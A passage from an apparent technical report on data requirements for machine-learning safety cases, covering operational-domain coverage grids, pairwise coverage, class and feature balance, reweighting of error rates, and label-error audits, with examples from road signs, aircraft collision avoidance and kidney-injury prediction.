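Local validation does not remove the relevance claim altogether either. The hospital still has to argue that its test patients resemble its future ones, on every ward and every scanner. Zech and colleagues warn that a model built and tested for a single hospital can still go wrong in this way, and give Mount Sinai's two departments as an example. Local validation narrows the claim from "these data match American hospitals" to "these data match this hospital next year", which is much easier to defend. A sensible safety case would make a local test a condition of use, with a pass mark and a named definition of the disease,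 and keep a modest general claim to explain why the model is worth testing there.

This approach is less useful to the makers of the stop-sign detector, because a car drives from one town into the next before anyone can label a few hundred signs there. They would have to test in some towns and argue that the others are similar, which is again a relevance claim.

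## Completeness: whether every operating condition is in the data

A team can test its stop-sign detector in dozens of towns without ever filming a sign in fog. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues treat such gaps under completeness. They want developers to show that the data sufficiently cover every dimension of variation in the ML safety requirements, and to search systematically for gaps. Developers usually do this by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and counting the examples in each.

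### Dividing the domain into cells

Developers list the conditions that vary, such as rain, fog and how much of the sign is hidden. They divide each condition into levels, and every combination of levels is a cell. Then they count the images in each cell and either fill the gaps or explain why the gaps don't matter. Car makers already use a similar procedure, the classification tree method, to choose test inputs, although *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for a tree.

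With two levels of rain and three of fog, the counts for stop signs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No fog | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rain** | 9,000 | 400 | 30 |
| **Heavy rain** | 600 | 12 | 0 |

The dataset covers five of the six cells (83%) if one image is enough to cover a cell, but three (50%) if a cell needs 50 images. The right minimum number of images depends on how low a failure rate the developers have to demonstrate in each cell.

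Realistic grids are much larger. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 classes of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, from fully visible to 70% hidden. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells. A systematic check might find no image of a 40 mph sign in light rain, half hidden, early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't have complete data, but they ask for evidence of where the gaps are and why the gaps don't undermine the model's safety.

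The number of cells depends heavily on the choice of levels. Occlusion in this example goes up in steps of 10 percentage points. Steps of five would give 15 occlusion levels and 31,605 cells. AMLAS therefore calls for an argument that justifies the levels as well as the counts. The example also treats rain, fog and snow as alternatives, so there is no cell for rain with fog.

The 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues makes rain and fog separate factors. Three of its six factors have four levels and the other three have three, so each class of sign has 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 cells. For 43 classes, that would be 74,304 cells. The roughly 52,000 German images in Hawkins's road-sign example couldn't fill them all, even if every image landed in a different cell.

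Developers can plan recordings to fill some of the gaps in a dataset. For *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) wanted to record driving data for trucks and trams around Darmstadt, Germany. They matched the GPS tracks of existing datasets to OpenStreetMap, a public map, and counted the features that matter to trucks. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of 1,000 city driving scenes, and ten in TruckScenes, which was recorded from a truck in Bavaria. There were 33 roundabouts that trucks could use within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, so the team knew where to drive to record more of them.

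This works for anything that appears on a map. Kroth and colleagues rate temporary changes, such as roadworks, and the behaviour of other road users as difficult to plan for, and weather data are only a rough guide. To cover those conditions, a team has to keep driving until they occur, stage them, or add synthetic images.

### Covering pairs instead of cells

Combinatorial testing asks for less than a full grid. A dataset has pairwise, or 2-way, coverage if every pair of levels from two different factors appears in at least one image. Heavy rain must appear somewhere with heavy fog, and heavy fog somewhere with a half-hidden sign, but the three needn't appear together. In general, *t*-way coverage is the share of all combinations of *t* levels that the dataset includes. For the six factors above, the numbers are:

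| *t* | Combinations to cover | Images needed, at the least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 183 | 16 |
| 3 | 847 | 64 |
| 6 (every cell) | 1,728 | 1,728 |

One image covers 15 pairs, so about 20 well-chosen images per class can cover all 183. They would occupy only about 1% of the cells.

The case for accepting this comes from conventional software, where testers have found that most failures depend on one or two input values and very few on more than a handful. The structure of programs helps explain why. The brake controller described earlier had a branch that skipped braking when the car was towing a trailer. That fault depends only on a stop sign and a trailer, so any test with both will expose it, whatever the weather.

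A neural network has no such branches. It adds up contributions from the whole image, so several mild difficulties can together cause a failure that no two of them would cause. Suppose a detector gives a clear stop sign a score of 0.90 and reports a sign at 0.50 or above, and each of the six factors lowers the score by 0.07 at its worst level. With five factors at their worst, the score is 0.55 and the detector still reports the sign, but with all six it is 0.48 and the detector misses it. The failure is in one cell out of 1,728, and a test set could include every pair of levels, and even every combination of levels for any five factors, without including that cell. The example is hypothetical, but this kind of failure is much more plausible in a network than in a program made of branches.

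There is some evidence that training data can work well without every combination of conditions if it includes every pair. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained robots on tasks that combined several instructions. Of the 64 possible tasks, 16 were chosen so that every pair of instruction values appeared exactly once. Robots trained on those 16 succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at tasks outside the training set, and robots trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% overall. Small training sets that merely included each value at least once did poorly.

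The result is encouraging for developers who can't collect a full grid of training data. It offers less support for a pairwise test set, because a test set has to expose the failures that remain after training, and these robots still failed on about one in five attempts.

### EASA's requirement on collision-avoidance data

DM-08 requires developers' test data to be complete, but EASA hasn't specified how they should demonstrate this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method and tries it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

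The system has five inputs. Dividing each into bins gives 55,296,000 cells.

| Input | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

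Two simplifications account for most of the reduction. In the simulations the intruder always flies level, so its vertical speed needs only one bin. The team also merges the nine previous advisories, reasoning that they don't describe the positions of the aircraft. That leaves 192,000 cells.

The team then removes cells that can't lead to a near-collision, which it defines as a height difference of less than 100 ft. At a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 ft/min, the greatest height difference that matters with *t* seconds to go is

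100 + (3,200 / 60) × *t* feet, up to the limit of 1,500

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 ft, so the team drops every cell with a larger gap. It also drops cells in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 cells, 60% fewer than before.

Finally, the team found that 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%, contained at least one of the 1.97 million rows of simulated data. Before the last two exclusions, the same data had filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells. More than two thirds of those filled cells were then excluded, probably because aircraft that have followed the advice are already moving apart. The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure isn't a criticism of the method. The method's most useful output is the list of 74,415 empty cells, because engineers can turn each one into a new simulated encounter.

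Stefani and colleagues' August 2026 paper, the source of the rating scale for Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier, places this count second in a two-stage check. Developers first confirm that the data are representative, one input at a time, and then look for missing combinations. They follow this order because fixing a distribution means adding data, which changes the combinations and makes any earlier count out of date.

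The paper carries out the first stage on simulations of the vertical system and its horizontal counterpart. An input passes if the data fill all its bins and follow the intended distribution.

| Input | Bins filled | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|
| *Vertical:* height difference | 89.7% | 1.04 (fail) |
| *Vertical:* own vertical speed | 64.4% | 1.55 (fail) |
| *Vertical:* time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) |
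| *Horizontal:* distance | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal:* bearing | 99.4% | 1.12 (fail) |
| *Horizontal:* relative heading | 95.3% | 1.16 (fail) |
| *Horizontal:* intruder's speed | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal:* time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) |

Four of the eight inputs fail, so both datasets would need more simulation before the second stage. Some of the failures may come from the targets, because the team assumed that height differences follow a broad normal distribution but concedes that realistic encounters cluster near small differences.

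Together, the two papers show that a dataset can cover most of each input's range but few of the combinations. The vertical system's three varying inputs individually fill 90%, 64% and 100% of their bins, but together they fill only 3.4% of the 192,000 cells. The two papers use somewhat different ranges and bins, so these figures are not exactly comparable. Many combinations are probably missing because the simulated aircraft began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before closest approach, so hardly any rows would combine a steep climb with 50 seconds remaining.

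Addressing representativeness before completeness works well if one row per cell is enough, because filling the 74,415 empty cells would add about 4% to the dataset. If each cell needed 100 rows, developers would have to add 7.4 million rows, nearly four times the original data, and then repeat the representativeness stage because the dataset's proportions would be quite different.

EASA may accept less than the full grid. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the operating parameters in a separate objective, LM-16. The vertical system's three varying inputs have 11,120 pairs of bins, far fewer than the full grid's 76,416 cells. Under either criterion, a covered cell shows only that a test was run there. The team is clear that it doesn't show the network gave the right advice.

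### Scenario coverage for driving

Road traffic is harder to divide into bins than an encounter between two aircraft, so researchers often describe it as a list of scenarios, such as crossing an intersection with a car close behind. In 2024 de Gelder, Buermann and op den Camp proposed two measures for such lists. Type I coverage is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover. Type II coverage is how much of the recorded driving fits any category on the list. A dataset with thousands of examples in every category has high Type I coverage, but if a fifth of the driving fits no category, its Type II coverage is 80%.

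Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, adapted the Type I measure for nuPlan, a public driving dataset. They defined nine patterns, including "approaches intersection" and "on roundabout", and counted how often each combination of patterns occurred. If *c* scenes contain a combination and developers want at least *n*, its coverage is

min(*n*, *c*) / *n*

With *n* = 1,000, a combination with 250 scenes scores 0.25, and one with 5,000 scores 1.

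The scene counts can overstate coverage because the scenes are snapshots taken every half second. The Boston data include 50 roundabout scenes, which amount to 25 seconds of driving and perhaps only two or three trips around a roundabout. A safety case should count separate encounters, as Kroth and colleagues did with roundabouts.

The same data also provide a figure similar to Type II. The nine patterns matched 97.8% of the 72,480 Boston scenes and 97.0% of the 179,144 Singapore scenes, leaving 1,618 and 5,457 unmatched. One of the unmatched scenes appears to show the car in a car park.

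Scenarios have to be labelled before they can be counted. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene. At that rate, their 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, would take at least 15,000 hours. Their labels were 68 types of traffic conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, taken from a large American study of everyday driving. They first tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 scenes that a mostly automated tool had labelled, then used the model to label 80,000 more. They trained SCOUT, a small network, to predict the model's labels from data the car's perception software already produces.

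SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, or about 180 hours for all 90,000. Averaged over the conflict types, its F1 score was 0.80, against 0.84 for the larger model. (F1 combines the share of flagged scenes that really contain the conflict with the share of real conflicts found, and 1 is perfect.)

An average like that can hide a serious completeness problem, because errors matter most in the categories with the fewest scenes. Suppose no scene in the dataset contains a certain kind of head-on conflict, and SCOUT wrongly flags it in 0.1% of scenes. The coverage report would then list 90 examples of a conflict that the data don't contain. A person could check all 90 in about two or three working days, so it would be sensible to use SCOUT for the common conflicts and check the rare ones by hand.

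### What a full grid assumes

Even with correct labels and no empty cells, a coverage figure supports a safety claim only if the listed conditions are the ones that affect the model. Braat and colleagues trained a route-planning network on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston, scoring each Boston scene by how well the Singapore data covered it, with a reduction for complex scenes. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so the score explained roughly 1% of the variation in error. They suggest that their patterns may leave out parts of the context that affect performance. One untested possibility is the difference in driving side, since traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. None of the nine patterns records this, so a Boston intersection counts as covered by thousands of Singapore intersections where the cars come from the other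 side.

A count also assumes that the model behaves the same way throughout a cell, so one test point can represent the rest. The merged advisories in VerticalCAS violate this assumption. The previous advisory is there to stop the system from telling a pilot to climb and then, a second later, to descend. Two encounters with identical positions and speeds can therefore need different advice if the previous advisory was to climb in one and to descend in the other. Both encounters fall in the same cell, and a row from either covers it. A network could give the right advice after a climb advisory and the wrong advice after a descend advisory, and coverage would still be 100%. Separating the nine advisories again would give 687,744 cells.

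Stop signs have the same problem, though it is less obvious. A branch across the left half of the sign and a snowdrift over the lower half both count as 50% occlusion, but the branch leaves the letters "OP" visible, while the snowdrift leaves the top half of all four letters visible.

Developers have to be right that the cells they leave empty cover only conditions that are impossible or harmless. Stefani and colleagues exclude encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, which they identify from the height difference and the aircraft's own vertical speed. For example, they exclude an aircraft that is 300 ft below the intruder and descending at 1,000 ft/min. That is safe if the intruder stays level, as it does in their simulations. But if the intruder is descending at 2,500 ft/min, which is well within the range in the original table, the gap closes at 1,500 ft/min and the two aircraft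 are at the same height after 12 seconds.

The reduction therefore keeps every safety-relevant combination only if the intruder flies level. Stefani and colleagues note that the height limit has to change if the intruder can manoeuvre, and the rule about aircraft moving apart needs the same correction. A safety case should list "the intruder flies level" as an assumption next to the coverage figure, because an assessor who sees only "76,416 of 76,416 cells covered" can't tell that the figure depends on it.

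Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to include unlikely combinations of conditions, even those that might seem too rare to matter. Their example is a vehicle using high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side.

### Estimating conditions that nobody listed

No grid has a cell for a condition that its authors didn't think of. Developers can still estimate how often such conditions will turn up, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If *N* observations include *N₁* kinds of thing that appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

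*N₁* / *N*

We can see why by removing one observation at random. The chance that nothing else in the data matches it is exactly *N₁* / *N*, because only things seen once have no other match.

Suppose developers record 50,000 encounters with stop signs and describe the conditions of each. If 60 kinds of condition appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is 60 / 50,000 = 0.12%, or about one in 833. A car that passes 40 stop signs a day would encounter a new kind about every three weeks. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would initially encounter nearly 50 a day.

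The estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep collecting data. If another 50,000 encounters reduce it only from 0.12% to 0.10%, the list is still far from complete, no matter how full the existing cells are. But the estimate covers only differences that someone records. If the labelling form has boxes for rain and fog but none for snow, labellers will record a snow-covered sign as "no rain, no fog", and it will never count as new. They need a free-text box, or at least an "other" category that someone reviews.

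The method also assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Driving data can easily break both assumptions. If developers counted video frames instead of encounters, an unusual sign that stayed in view for two seconds would appear in dozens of frames. Almost nothing would appear exactly once, so the estimate would fall close to zero even though the list of conditions was no more complete. Recordings made between May and September can give a precise estimate of how often new conditions arise in summer, but not in winter.

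The share of unmatched scenes varies by place. It was 2.2% in Boston and 3.0% in Singapore, so developers who used the Boston figure to predict Singapore's would have been about a quarter too low. The estimate also counts every new condition equally, so a sign with a sticker on it adds as much as one lying face down in the road after a storm. Developers still have to look at the new conditions and judge which are dangerous.

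### Deriving the conditions from data

If people are so likely to leave things out, developers could let the recordings define the operating conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this by giving every recorded state a zone of influence, which is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state *x*, they combine the influences *a₁* to *a_N* of all the recorded states:

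1 − (1 − *a₁*(*x*)) × … × (1 − *a_N*(*x*))

Two nearby recordings with influences of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if the result is above a threshold. The team sets this threshold so that about 10% of the valid recordings not used to construct the domain fall outside it.

The new method deals well with gaps in the middle of the data. When the team removed a region of the vertical system's data and drew the simplest boundary around the rest, 54.7% of test points from the missing region fell inside the boundary, compared with 4.2% for the new method. Recordings also capture connections that experts find hard to write down in advance, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

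The team then compared the derived domains with the known ones for the two collision-avoidance systems. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were in the known domain. But the method accepted only 59% of the test states in the known domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

Restricting a system to conditions covered by its data may be reasonable for a delivery robot that can stop and wait. It won't work for a collision-avoidance system, which has to respond to an encounter even if nobody has recorded one like it. Christensen and colleagues also acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay in the derived domain if they are in the recordings, and they haven't tested how the method performs when operating conditions differ from those in development. They present the method as a supplement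 to expert judgement.

If developers derive the list of conditions from a dataset and then check the same dataset against it, the check is circular. The dataset will look nearly complete whatever it contains, much as SMIRK's data did when the simulator's catalogue supplied the types of pedestrian. The check is informative only if the list and the dataset come from different sources, for example if experts wrote the list and later extended it using recordings from other cars in other seasons.

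Recordings are particularly useful for challenging exclusions. If engineers have marked heavy rain with heavy fog as impossible, a single recorded example proves them wrong. Finding no example is much weaker evidence that the combination is impossible. If 50,000 independent encounters include none with that combination, developers can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 encounter in 17,000. The fleet of 1,000 cars could still meet two stop signs a day in those conditions.

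## Balance: how many examples each case needs

Once developers know which conditions their data must contain, they must decide how many examples of each to collect. A dataset has class balance if it contains a similar number of examples for each answer the model can give, such as "stop sign" or "give-way sign". It has feature balance if the numbers are also similar across the circumstances of the examples, such as the light in a photograph or the sex of a patient.

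Hawkins and colleagues include both classes and features under balance, and warn that a dataset with the same number of examples in each class can still have a bias in a critical feature. The 2025 version of AMLAS by Paterson and colleagues includes only classes under balance and moves features to completeness. It describes equal numbers of examples in each class as ideal, but asks only for enough examples of each class to meet the ML safety requirements.

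These two invented datasets both have 1,000 signs in each class:

| | Stop, day | Stop, night | Give way, day | Give way, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| Dataset B | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |

Dataset A lacks feature balance because only 100 of its 2,000 images show night. Dataset B has 1,000 images each of day and night, but 95% of its images show either a stop sign by day or a give-way sign at night. A model could classify all of those images correctly from the light alone. Separate counts of classes and light would not reveal this problem, so developers also need to count the classes within each condition.

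### What balance does to an error rate

Balance usually conflicts with representativeness. If a car meets 5% of its signs at night, a representative test set has 5% night images, while one balanced between day and night has 50%.

Suppose a balanced test set has 1,000 day images and 1,000 night images, and the model gets 1% of the day images and 10% of the night images wrong. That makes 10 + 100 = 110 errors, a raw error rate of 5.5%. On the road, the rate would be

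0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

Developers can calculate the error rate in operation from the balanced test set by reweighting it. They weight each image by its condition's share of operation divided by that condition's share of the test set, which is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for day and 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for night. The 10 day errors and 100 night errors then count as 10 × 1.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 29 errors in 2,000 images, or 1.45%.

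The 1.45% is the right error rate to cite for all of the model's driving, but a claim about driving at night needs the 10% figure. A safety case that gave only the overall rate would leave out the model's main weakness. The 5.5% applies to a car that meets half its signs at night, and such a car may not exist.

The raw figure can also mislead developers who use it to choose between models. A second model that gets 2% of day images and 6% of night images wrong has an error rate of 4% on the balanced set, better than the first model's 5.5%. On the road its error rate is 2.2%, worse than the first model's 1.45%.

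Reweighting depends on the 5% figure, which must come from a source other than the test set. If the car meets 40% of its signs in the dark in December, the first model's error rate that month is 4.6%. The method also assumes that the night images resemble the nights the car will encounter. If all of them were filmed under street lights, reweighting cannot correct for the lack of unlit roads.

### Different reasons in training and testing

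Developers balance a test set so that each case has enough examples for a usable estimate of its error rate. A representative set of 2,000 images would have 100 night images and about 10 errors on them, so five more errors by chance would raise the estimated night error rate from 10% to 15%. In the balanced set, which has 1,000 night images, five more errors would raise it from 10% to 10.5%. The balanced set gives a slightly less precise estimate of the overall error rate because it has fewer day images.

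In training, balancing is meant to give the algorithm enough signal to learn the rare case. Collecting more examples of it is usually best, but developers can also repeat the ones they have (oversampling), discard common ones (undersampling), or give errors on rare examples more weight in the loss. Including each of the 50 night-time stop signs in dataset A 19 times would bring the count to 950, but the model would still have only 50 signs to learn from and might memorise them. Copies in a test set are worse, because they make the performance estimate look more certain without adding evidence.

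Oversampling a class also changes the model's predicted probabilities, because it shifts the class frequencies, like the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Suppose 4% of patients develop a complication, and developers oversample them until they make up half the training data. The overall odds of a complication rise from 4 to 96 in the original data to 1 to 1 in the new data, so a model that fits the new data perfectly multiplies every patient's odds by 24. A patient with a true risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then gets odds of 24 to 9, or a predicted risk of 73%.

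Developers can divide the odds by 24 to undo this, but they first have to notice it. The AUC won't reveal it, because multiplying everyone's odds by 24 leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. An alarm set at 50% on the oversampled model would go off for the same patients as an alarm set at 4% on the original. In this ideal case, oversampling has the same effect on alarms as lowering the threshold. Real models don't fit perfectly, so oversampling may also improve or worsen the ranking.

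Oversampling a condition needn't distort a detector's probabilities. If developers add night images with and without stop signs in the usual proportion, the correct probability that any given image contains a stop sign stays the same. But if every added night image contains a stop sign, the detector will learn that darkness makes a stop sign more likely.

### A kidney model with few women in its data

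In 2019 DeepMind described a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The model learned from the records of American military veterans, 93.6% of them male. Hawkins and colleagues use it as their example of a missing balance requirement. They argue that the developers should have explicitly specified the balance of the sexes in the data, because doctors would use the model for both men and women.

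The data did suit use in veterans' hospitals. Nearly all patients there are men, so the dataset was broadly representative, and a check on its proportions would have found few problems.

Researchers at the University of Michigan examined the consequences in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The full results are in Cao's dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024). According to Cao, DeepMind's model caught 44.8% of episodes in women and 56.0% in men. DeepMind hadn't released the model, so the team approximated it with decision trees, using data from 278,813 patients at 118 veterans' hospitals. The approximation was weaker than DeepMind's own tree model, with an AUC of 0.820 against 0.889 for injury of any severity, so the two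 may not fail in quite the same way.

The team tested its model on veterans and on patients at Michigan's own hospital, where half the patients are women. It then trained the model further on 33,077 Michigan hospital stays, which added ten trees to the original 160, and tested the extended model on both groups. The table gives the AUCs for severe injury (stage 3 or worse).

| Model | Tested on | Women | Men |
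|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Veterans | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| Original | Michigan | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Extended | Michigan | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Extended | Veterans | 0.691 | 0.828 |

The original model scored 0.834 overall for severe injury among veterans, almost the same as its score for men, so the overall figure did not reveal that it scored only 0.711 for women. The gap was also largely confined to severe cases. For injury of any severity, the model scored 0.794 for women and 0.819 for men among veterans, and did slightly better for women at Michigan.

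Data were scarcest for severe injury in women. Only 94 women in the veterans' dataset developed it in hospital. About 64% of the patients went into the training set, so the 178,453 training patients probably included around 60 of these women.

Equal numbers of men and women would therefore have been a poor data requirement. The team could have met it by discarding 158,287 of the 168,370 men in the training set, which would still have contained only about 60 women with severe injury. If the requirement had instead set a minimum number of women at each stage of injury, the team would have had to find more women with severe injury.

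### Whether rebalancing helps

The extra training narrowed the gap between the sexes at Michigan from 0.064 to 0.030, but this can't be credited to rebalancing alone, because the new training data came from a different hospital as well as having a different share of women. Men's scores also rose, and for stage 2 injury or worse the gains were almost the same, with AUC going from 0.650 to 0.814 for women and from 0.662 to 0.824 for men. Most of that improvement probably came from training on local patients. A cleaner experiment would have trained a second model on the same number of Michigan men and compared the two.

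Among veterans, the gap widened slightly, from 0.128 to 0.138. To check whether differences between the patients explained the gap, Cao selected Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in average age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The extended model scored 0.856 for severe injury in this group, compared with 0.691 for the female veterans. Cao therefore suspects the cause is a difference in how veterans' hospitals treat women. She says in the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* that the discrepancies "cannot be explained simply on the basis of sample size."

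That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The veterans' test set held a fifth of the patients, so it probably included only about 19 women with severe injury. The 95% confidence interval for the original model's 0.711 runs from 0.652 to 0.770, which is too narrow because it treats repeated predictions for one patient as independent. The study also doesn't rule out a shortage of examples. If women receive different care in veterans' hospitals, adding women from Michigan would not supply the examples the model needs.

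Other studies suggest that a skewed dataset doesn't always produce a skewed model. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) tested whether intensive-care models trained on one sex would work on the other. After correction for the different rates of injury, both a decision-tree model and a neural network did, though both did worse on patients aged 16 to 30. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both women and men, but about 0.79 for patients with sepsis or liver cirrhosis. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of predicting injury in people who are already so ill. If so, more examples of these patients might not help much.

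Imbalance may do more harm in imaging. Cao cites research in which medical image models trained mostly on men did poorly on women. An uneven count is therefore a good reason to test each group separately, but it doesn't show whether the model fails or whether more data would fix it.

### More data where errors do more harm

Developers can also set each condition's share of the data according to the harm an error would do, rather than making the shares equal or representative. Salay and Czarnecki's rule about higher-risk inputs implies this approach.

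The argument starts from the expected harm in each condition, which is the condition's share of operation times the error rate times the harm per error. Suppose that missing a sign at night does five times as much harm as missing one by day. For the first road-sign model above, day contributes 0.95 × 1% × 1 = 0.95% and night contributes 0.05 × 10% × 5 = 2.5%. Night therefore accounts for 72% of the expected harm, though it is only 5% of the driving.

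Developers can bring the average training loss closer to expected harm by making each condition's share of the data proportional to its share of operation times the harm per error. For example, if night makes up 5% of operation and an error at night does five times as much harm as one during the day, night's share of the data would be 0.05 × 5 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 5), or 21%.

| Harm of a night error, relative to day | Night's share of the training data |
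|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |

The same ratio determines which of the two models is safer. The second, which has the lower error rate at night, is safer if a night error does more than 4.75 times the harm of a day error. Below that, the first is safer.

The harm ratio has to come from outside the data. Hawkins and colleagues accept this for AMLAS as a whole, which takes acceptable risk targets from domain experts or regulators. They also describe a system that sorts eye patients into four levels of urgency, where sending an urgent case for observation is a worse mistake than sending a semi-urgent one. Clinicians have to decide how much worse, and if they get it wrong, the dataset will reproduce their mistake. A hazard that nobody identified will get no extra data.

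The alternatives also have this weakness. By the same calculation, developers who use a representative training set implicitly assume that every error is equally harmful, and those who split the data equally between day and night implicitly assume that a night error is 19 times as harmful as a day error. If developers state a ratio of 5 instead, an assessor can at least challenge it.

Developers can also test how much the exact ratio matters. If experts agree only that it lies between 2 and 10, developers can train one model with 10% night images and another with 34%, then compare their errors by day and at night. If the results are nearly the same, the experts don't need to agree on an exact ratio.

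## Accuracy: label errors and what they do to performance claims

Developers who count night-time stop signs, or weight errors on them more heavily, rely on people having labelled those signs correctly. Labelling errors have several causes, which need different remedies.

A random slip happens when a labeller who knows the answer clicks the wrong button, for example "give way" for a clear stop sign. A second labeller is unlikely to make the same slip.

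A systematic error recurs whenever the same circumstances do. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that code used to calculate labels for MedCalc, a medical test set, counted one item twice when adding up a patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Any label calculated with that code is too high, and rerunning the code repeats the error.

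Sometimes competent labellers disagree because there is no settled answer. Suppose road workers have put a bin bag over a stop sign at a junction that isn't open yet. One labeller marks the sign because it is there, and another leaves it out because no driver has to stop. Asking ten more people would only show how many people hold each view. The developers have to decide what the car should do and write a labelling rule to match.

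Labellers often can't prevent label errors themselves. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) lists 18 types of annotation error in the supply chain for automated driving. They include ambiguous instructions, insufficient guidance and labellers who don't know what the data are for.

### What audits have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. It used confident learning (*Confident Learning*, 2019) to find likely label errors without reviewing every label by hand. A model predicts the label of each example without having trained on it. The method compares these predictions with the recorded labels to estimate how many examples of each class are labelled as each other class, such as tigers labelled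 as cheetahs. It then flags that many examples, starting with those where the predictions most strongly favour another label.

Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

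These figures are minimums because the crowd workers saw only flagged examples. Experts also reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs and judged 16% of the labels wrong, which raised the dataset's estimated error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%.

Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The ranking reversed only when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models on just the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The paper suggests that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic errors. However, the selection of images probably explains part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 helped flag the images, and each corrected label was the alternative the method had proposed from that network's predictions. This favours similar networks, and ResNet-50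 itself rose to second.

Two other audits of the same 50,000 ImageNet labels, one from the year before and one from 2026, found different error rates. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two complete relabelings, ReaL and ReImageNet.

| Audit of ImageNet | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers, flagged images only (2021) | 5.8% |
| Experts, estimate for all images (2021) | nearly 20% |
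| ReaL (2020) | 15.7% |
| ReImageNet (2026) | 11.1% |

Much of the gap between 20% and 11.1% comes from different definitions of a label error. The experts counted a label as wrong if the image also showed a second valid class, whereas under ReImageNet a label is correct if it matches any object in the image. Without the images that showed a second valid class, the experts' estimate drops to about 9%. Even so, ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images.

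The most common label error in driving data is a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four image collections, including KITTI and Cityscapes, two standard street-scene datasets. They estimate from expert checks that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. Wrong class labels were far rarer, affecting 2.6% of the original objects in KITTI and 0.1% in Cityscapes.

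The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers had marked "don't care", and many of the missing objects are small. Missing labels for objects at least 40 pixels tall with a clear class amount to 2.4% of KITTI's original total. Whether a safety case can ignore the smaller objects depends on how far ahead the car has to detect them. The random check of finished boxes in the UK road-sign example would not have found missing labels, because it covered only signs that already had boxes.

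Medical test sets can have even higher rates of label error. An automated audit of MedCalc flagged 279 of 1,047 labels (26.6%) as likely errors, and physicians reviewed seven of the flags and agreed with all of them. If those seven were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 65% of the flags are right, and therefore that at least 17% of all the labels are wrong.

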